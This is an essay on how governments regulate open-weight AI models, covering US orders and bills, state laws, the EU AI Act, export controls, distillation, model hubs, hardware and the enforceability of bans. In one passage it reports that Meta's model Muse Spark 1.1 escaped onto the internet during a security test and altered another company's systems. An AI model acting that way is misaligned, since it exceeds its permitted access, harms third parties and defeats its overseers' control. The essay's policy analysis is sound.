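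People who defend open weights also have both disputes in mind. Their best-known statement is Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24. Fortune (2026) reported 25 corporate signatories that day, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 235 by August 2. A version from later in August lists about 270, including Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

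The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They argue against prohibition because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and because relying on a few closed models would leave the country with a few points of failure. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, pay for shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions".

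Amodei replied that tests before release should decide which models are too dangerous. His position conflicts with the letter less than the public quarrel suggested, because a law could require the test he wants for each model without the ban on a whole category of models that the signatories oppose. The two sides would still disagree about how much danger is too much, and a strict enough test would amount to a ban on the strongest open models.

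### What the United States asks of developers now

American policy has mostly favoured open weights. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) called for a study of models with widely available weights, and NTIA published the study in July 2024. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight models, as Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes.

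Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a federal review of the most capable models. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking skill to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not create a mandatory licence for developing or publishing a model. Because the threshold depends only on hacking skill, a model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered.

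In practice, companies have had less choice than the order suggests. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in a limited preview at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing it widely. In September, the heads of several leading companies, including Meta and Google, signed a voluntary accord with Trump that includes internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A White House task force has since told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by December 31.

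The US government's AI risk review seems to leave out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that this exclusion is one of the few known details of a secretive programme and attributes it partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies. But the order refers throughout to "AI models" and never mentions open weights, so officials could include them without a new order.

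MacCarthy thinks open-weight models should be reviewed too. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of a newer version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publication should excuse that version from review. The usual objection is that reviewing an open model is pointless because people can strip its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can defeat safeguards on closed models too. A better answer is that reviewers can test a version without safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This test matters more for an open model because the developer can't withdraw the weights if reviewers find a problem later.

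Several states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. None of these laws prohibits developers from publishing weights.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and cloud companies to monitor customers developing AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers, so supporters of open weights saw the bill as effectively a ban on releasing them. Legislators narrowed the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, but the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

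### Three proposals in Congress

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and will have three proposals for regulating frontier AI to consider. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, so none is certain to become law.

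The July version of the FRONTIER Act applies to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). That threshold may miss the best open-weight models. By the usual formula for training compute, counting only active parameters, Kimi K3.1 Pro would reach it after about 160 trillion tokens and Amazon Ergo after about 300 trillion. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, and Moonshot may have trained Kimi on far more text than that, but a mixture-of-experts model can become very capable while staying under the threshold. The regulator could raise the threshold but could not lower it to cover such models.

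The threshold counts later modifications as well as the original training. A small company that substantially altered a model above the limit might have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks. The regulator would have 180 days to define "substantial". The summary doesn't rule out a definition that includes a hobbyist's 20-minute fine-tuning run, though that would be odd. The heavier duties, such as annual audits, would apply only to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

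Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model in an emergency for 45 days, or for 90 after a fuller finding. The order would restrict the developer, so it could stop a company from publishing weights, but if the weights were already public, it would only stop the company itself from running the model. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill to keep stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

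Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This would affect open weights more than either of the other proposals would, because the approval would come while the developer still had the only copies. A regulator could allow a company to host a model but not to publish it. However, an American approval requirement can't stop Moonshot from uploading weights in China.

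The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Its effect on open weights depends largely on whether a developer would be liable for a copy that somebody else had altered. If so, few companies would risk publishing a capable model. Otherwise, the rule would do little about deliberate misuse, because a hacker who tells a model to attack a bank intends the attack.

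Two narrower drafts would affect open weights less. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system. It covers only systems that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, which leaves out a model that a developer gives away. Anthropic has written a bill under which the government would have to persuade a federal judge before blocking a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

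### The European Union's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning finished products, and for the general-purpose models inside them. Under Article 2, the Act "does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences", with exceptions for high-risk uses, banned practices and systems that must tell people they are dealing with AI.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts developers from two duties if they release a model under a free licence and publish its weights and information about its design and use. They don't have to keep technical documents for the authorities or supply documentation to companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

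Article 53 continues: "This exception shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks." The exception rests on the assumption that openness already gives outsiders much of the information the paperwork would. That reasoning doesn't cover dangerous abilities, because publishing a model that can attack networks doesn't make it safer. The Act's preamble also says that developers may find it harder to comply once they have released an open model.

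The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations in training, a tenth of the American threshold. Kimi K3.1 Pro would pass that mark after training on about 16 trillion tokens, so the presumption very probably applies to it. If so, its developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, though protecting it against theft makes little sense once anyone can download the files.

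The European Commission explained in July 2025 which licences count as free. A licence fails if it bans commercial use, sets limits based on the number of users, or requires a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. Moonshot's and Amazon's licences require large companies that resell the model to sign an agreement, so neither is likely to qualify, whatever the model's size. OpenAI's gpt-oss probably qualifies, because it has an Apache 2.0 licence and only 5.1 billion active parameters.

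Someone who modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and then only for the modification. Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train, so its limit would be about 2.4 × 10²³. The small fine-tuning run that costs about a dollar uses one 500,000th of that.

This test protects hobbyists from rules written for large companies, but it measures only how much computing a change takes, not what the change does. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing, so the person who does it does not become the model's legal provider. The original developer remains responsible for the original model, and a company that builds the altered one into a product must follow the rules for products. Someone who uses the altered model for purely personal reasons has no duties under the Act.

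The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. The rules apply to foreign companies that offer models in Europe, although collecting a fine from a company with no European business would be difficult.

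| Rule | Status | Which models or companies it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | in force | more than 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | in force | more than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | bill | more than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending |
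| AI Kill Switch Act | bill | more than $100 million in training computing and at least $500 million in revenue from the system |
| Anthropic's draft | private draft | very large models from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |

Revenue thresholds suit closed models, whose developers earn money roughly in proportion to use. They are a poor measure of how widely an open-weight model is used, since millions of people may use it without paying the developer.

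### Britain and China

Britain's Labour Party promised in 2024 to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the plan. Ministers postponed the bill several times and had still not published it by early 2026. Britain's influence therefore comes mainly from AISI, which can test models and publish its findings but has no legal power to delay a release. Open weights make part of its work easier because AISI can download a published model without asking the developer.

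China's government supports open models. The State Council, the country's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House report. Luong writes that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and charge much less than foreign competitors for hosted access.

Chinese rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer services to the public in China. These companies must control what their models generate, and many must register their models with the authorities. The rules don't cover people who run a model privately or developers that don't offer their models to the Chinese public.

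China's openness seems to have limits. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and Chinese licences have begun to require separate agreements from large companies. If China stopped publishing its best models, Americans who worry about dangerous capability would have less to fear from new releases, but companies that rely on Chinese models would be worse off, as the House chairmen warn.

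### Why export controls struggle once weights are public

Export controls require a licence before something leaves the country or reaches a foreigner. The government can check a shipment of chips at a port, and a company can close a foreign customer's account. But a published file is available everywhere at once, and the developer has no list of recipients.

American export rules generally exclude software and information that anyone can obtain freely. The first controls on model weights, which the Biden administration wrote in January 2025, exempted open-weight models and covered only closed ones trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as the law firm King & Spalding explained at the time. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Just Security, a journal of law and national security, calls controls on open models "porous and ineffective" and recommends that governments instead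 decide how each model should be released according to its risks.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers on an AI model for the first time, ordering Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited a possible way around the models' hacking safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The Harvard Law Review notes that lawyers still disagree about whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner types a question and gets an answer.

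The next day, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised that companies anywhere could download it. Lawfare calls this the market's reply, though Z.ai had surely planned the release before it heard of the order. The US government could shut off the American models within hours because Anthropic ran them, but it had no similar way to shut off the Chinese one.

US export law also does not stop Americans from importing a Chinese model. To block such imports, the government would need other powers, such as those the Commerce Department used in 2024 to ban the Russian security company Kaspersky from selling software in the United States. The department did not penalise people who kept using copies they already had.

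A licence requirement for American developers who want to publish weights would be more practical, since it would apply before anyone else had a copy. It would probably be challenged in court. In the 1990s, programmers challenged export controls on encryption software, and two federal appeals courts treated source code as speech protected by the constitution. No appeals court has decided whether the same is true of a model's weights, which people can't read the way they read source code.

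Khawam concludes that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The most important is the supply of advanced chips, which developers need to train the next model. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule on November 16 against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Such controls may delay a future Chinese model, but they don't affect the ones people have already downloaded. Another Just Security article argues that the controls can gain time but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

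### The dispute over distillation

American companies accuse Chinese developers of copying their models by distillation, which they see as theft. According to the House chairmen, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks that hid their identity to collect answers from American models.

The signatories of the July letter accept that unlawful copying from closed models is a real problem, but they want narrow legal remedies for it. They also want the government to distinguish it from distillation in general, which developers everywhere use to improve and test models. Many of the signatories benefit from cheap open models, regardless of how those models became good.

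MacCarthy reports that Nvidia and smaller technology companies lobbied against restrictions on Chinese open models, which some officials had suggested the administration would impose in retaliation for distillation. Such restrictions would have cut off American companies' access to the models because of how the developers trained them, whether or not the models were dangerous.

Bills in Congress would punish the developers instead. Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the government identify Chinese and Russian offenders and consider sanctions. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes two kinds of sanctions. One is placement on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to a company. Z.ai is already on that list but has still produced some of the strongest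 open-weight models of 2026. The other would use the president's emergency economic powers, which can prohibit all dealings with a company. This might make it illegal for an American hub to distribute the company's models, although the law behind those powers exempts "informational materials", which could include weights.

A separate bipartisan bill would make it easier for AI companies to share information about distillation attempts, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). This seems more useful, because a company can block a suspicious account before it collects enough answers to train on. None of these bills would affect a hobbyist who distils an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1, whose licence allows it.

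### Model hubs and hosting companies

No American law requires a hub to test models for dangerous abilities before it distributes them. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting websites to let people report illegal content and to deal with the reports. A hub therefore has a clear duty to act on a model made to produce child abuse images, but no clear duty to act on a language model that refuses fewer requests than the original, because European law doesn't ban such models.

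MacCarthy proposes that governments make hubs and cloud companies remove models that fail a safety review. A rule for hubs would affect a person at home only when they wanted to download another model. They could keep using the files they already had without telling anyone.

Hosting companies are easier to regulate because they have customers, contracts and servers that can be switched off. In October the Department of Homeland Security published an order barring DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. This kind of rule restricts only the customer, so hosts can still offer the model to everyone else. The House chairmen want to extend the ban to other Chinese models and to have companies find out which models their software contains. Uren reports that DoorDash already treats everything a Chinese model produces as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering.

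Governments could also require hosts and cloud companies to check who their customers are. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs. Identity checks would make it riskier to rent a machine for an attack and would help investigators afterwards. They would not affect somebody who runs a model on their own hardware, as the operator in Taiwan did.

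### Hardware

Hardware controls mostly concern data-centre chips bound for China, though they have also affected hobbyists there. Since late 2023, American rules have prevented Nvidia from selling the RTX 4090, a gaming card, in China without a licence. Congress is considering stricter rules for the most advanced chips, and Nvidia has said it will require some foreign cloud companies to verify where its chips are. In the United States and Europe, anyone may buy a gaming card without explaining what it is for.

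A rule that reached home users would have to cover a wide range of ordinary equipment, because the graphics cards and laptops that run these models are the same ones people buy to play games and edit films. A government could more realistically ask sellers to report unusual orders, such as sixteen DGX Sparks for a private address, but a buyer could get around this by splitting the order between several shops or buying second-hand.

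The memory shortage has done more than any law to keep large models out of homes. But it is a poor substitute for a rule, because it affects students as much as criminals and will ease when manufacturers build more factories.

### The person at home

Criminal law applies to everyone, whatever model they use and wherever it runs. Trump's June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws against hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. Prosecutors can apply these laws without defining an open-weight model or setting a size threshold. But police usually learn of a crime only after someone has been harmed, and they can rarely arrest a hacker in an unfriendly country.

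Few governments have tried to punish people merely for having a model. Britain plans to do so for models made to produce child abuse images, with an offence that covers both possession and supply. The offence is workable because such a model, unlike a general language model, has an obvious illegal purpose.

Senator Josh Hawley made the most sweeping American proposal in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1. His bill would have banned imports of AI technology from China, with penalties that could include up to 20 years in prison. Read literally, it covered anyone who downloaded a DeepSeek model. Congress has not passed it, and neither the House chairmen's report nor any of the three main proposals on frontier AI would punish private users that way.

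### Could a government enforce a ban?

If Congress outlawed an open-weight model a month after its release for failing a safety test, large American companies would stop using it almost at once. Some are already nervous. Cursor, for example, told the House committees that it would look into phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". American hubs would delete the files, and Amazon and other hosts would stop offering the model.

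The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that such a ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, because criminals abroad would download the model anyway. MacCarthy replies that people would need a hub like Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company to run them, and American law can reach both. He compares the ban to laws on guns and child abuse images, which reduce harm even though some people break them.

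MacCarthy overstates how hard the files would be to find. Alibaba runs its own hub, ModelScope, in China, and people can also pass files directly from one computer to another, as they did with Meta's first LLaMA models. On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, a 15 GB model takes 20 minutes to download. Kimi K3 takes about 35 hours, which is inconvenient but possible.

Running the model is a bigger obstacle, so MacCarthy's argument is much stronger here. Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 at home, so a ban would cut off most of its American users, except those willing to rent servers abroad. A ban would do far less to stop people from using a model that fits on a gaming graphics card. Small models have been catching up with last year's large ones, so a ban on a particular level of ability would also become harder to enforce each year.

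How well a ban works also depends on its purpose. A ban meant to make American companies less dependent on China would probably succeed, because the managers it has to influence obey the law. If the aim is to keep a dangerous ability away from criminals, the people who matter most are the least likely to obey, though some would still give up or settle for a weaker model. Defenders would obey the ban, so a company in Hugging Face's position in July could not have used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in.

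A government has a much better chance of restricting a model before its weights are public. An American regulator could stop an American developer from publishing a model, and no one would have to track down copies. Stopping a Chinese developer would require China's cooperation. MacCarthy suggests making a safety review a condition of access to the American market for every model, open or closed, which would give China a reason to negotiate. Moonshot hopes to earn money from American companies that host its models, so it would have something to lose. A developer that wanted only influence, or that published its weights without seeking income from abroad, would have much less to lose.

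### Protecting the targets

Some measures work whatever model an attacker uses, because they make the attack itself harder. Trump's June order sets up a clearinghouse in which the government and AI companies look for software flaws, confirm them and coordinate the fixes. It also tells officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. These organisations are the most likely to install fixes late, and an attacker running GLM-5.3 at home needs only one flaw they haven't fixed.

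In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers since September 2026 to report flaws in their products that attackers are already using. From December 2027, they will also have to supply security updates for a set period. The law should reduce the number of devices that never receive fixes, but it can't prevent someone from using a model to work out an attack from a published fix.

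For biological weapons, the equivalent measure is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A 2024 US framework required screening only when the buyer was spending federal research money, and in May 2025 Trump told officials to replace the framework. A law that covered every seller would hinder an attacker whether the instructions came from an altered model, a closed model or a textbook.

The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, websites have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law covers both an image from Grok and one from a private copy of Stable Diffusion, so the victim doesn't have to find out which model made it. But it applies only after someone has posted the image, and it can't remove copies other people have saved.
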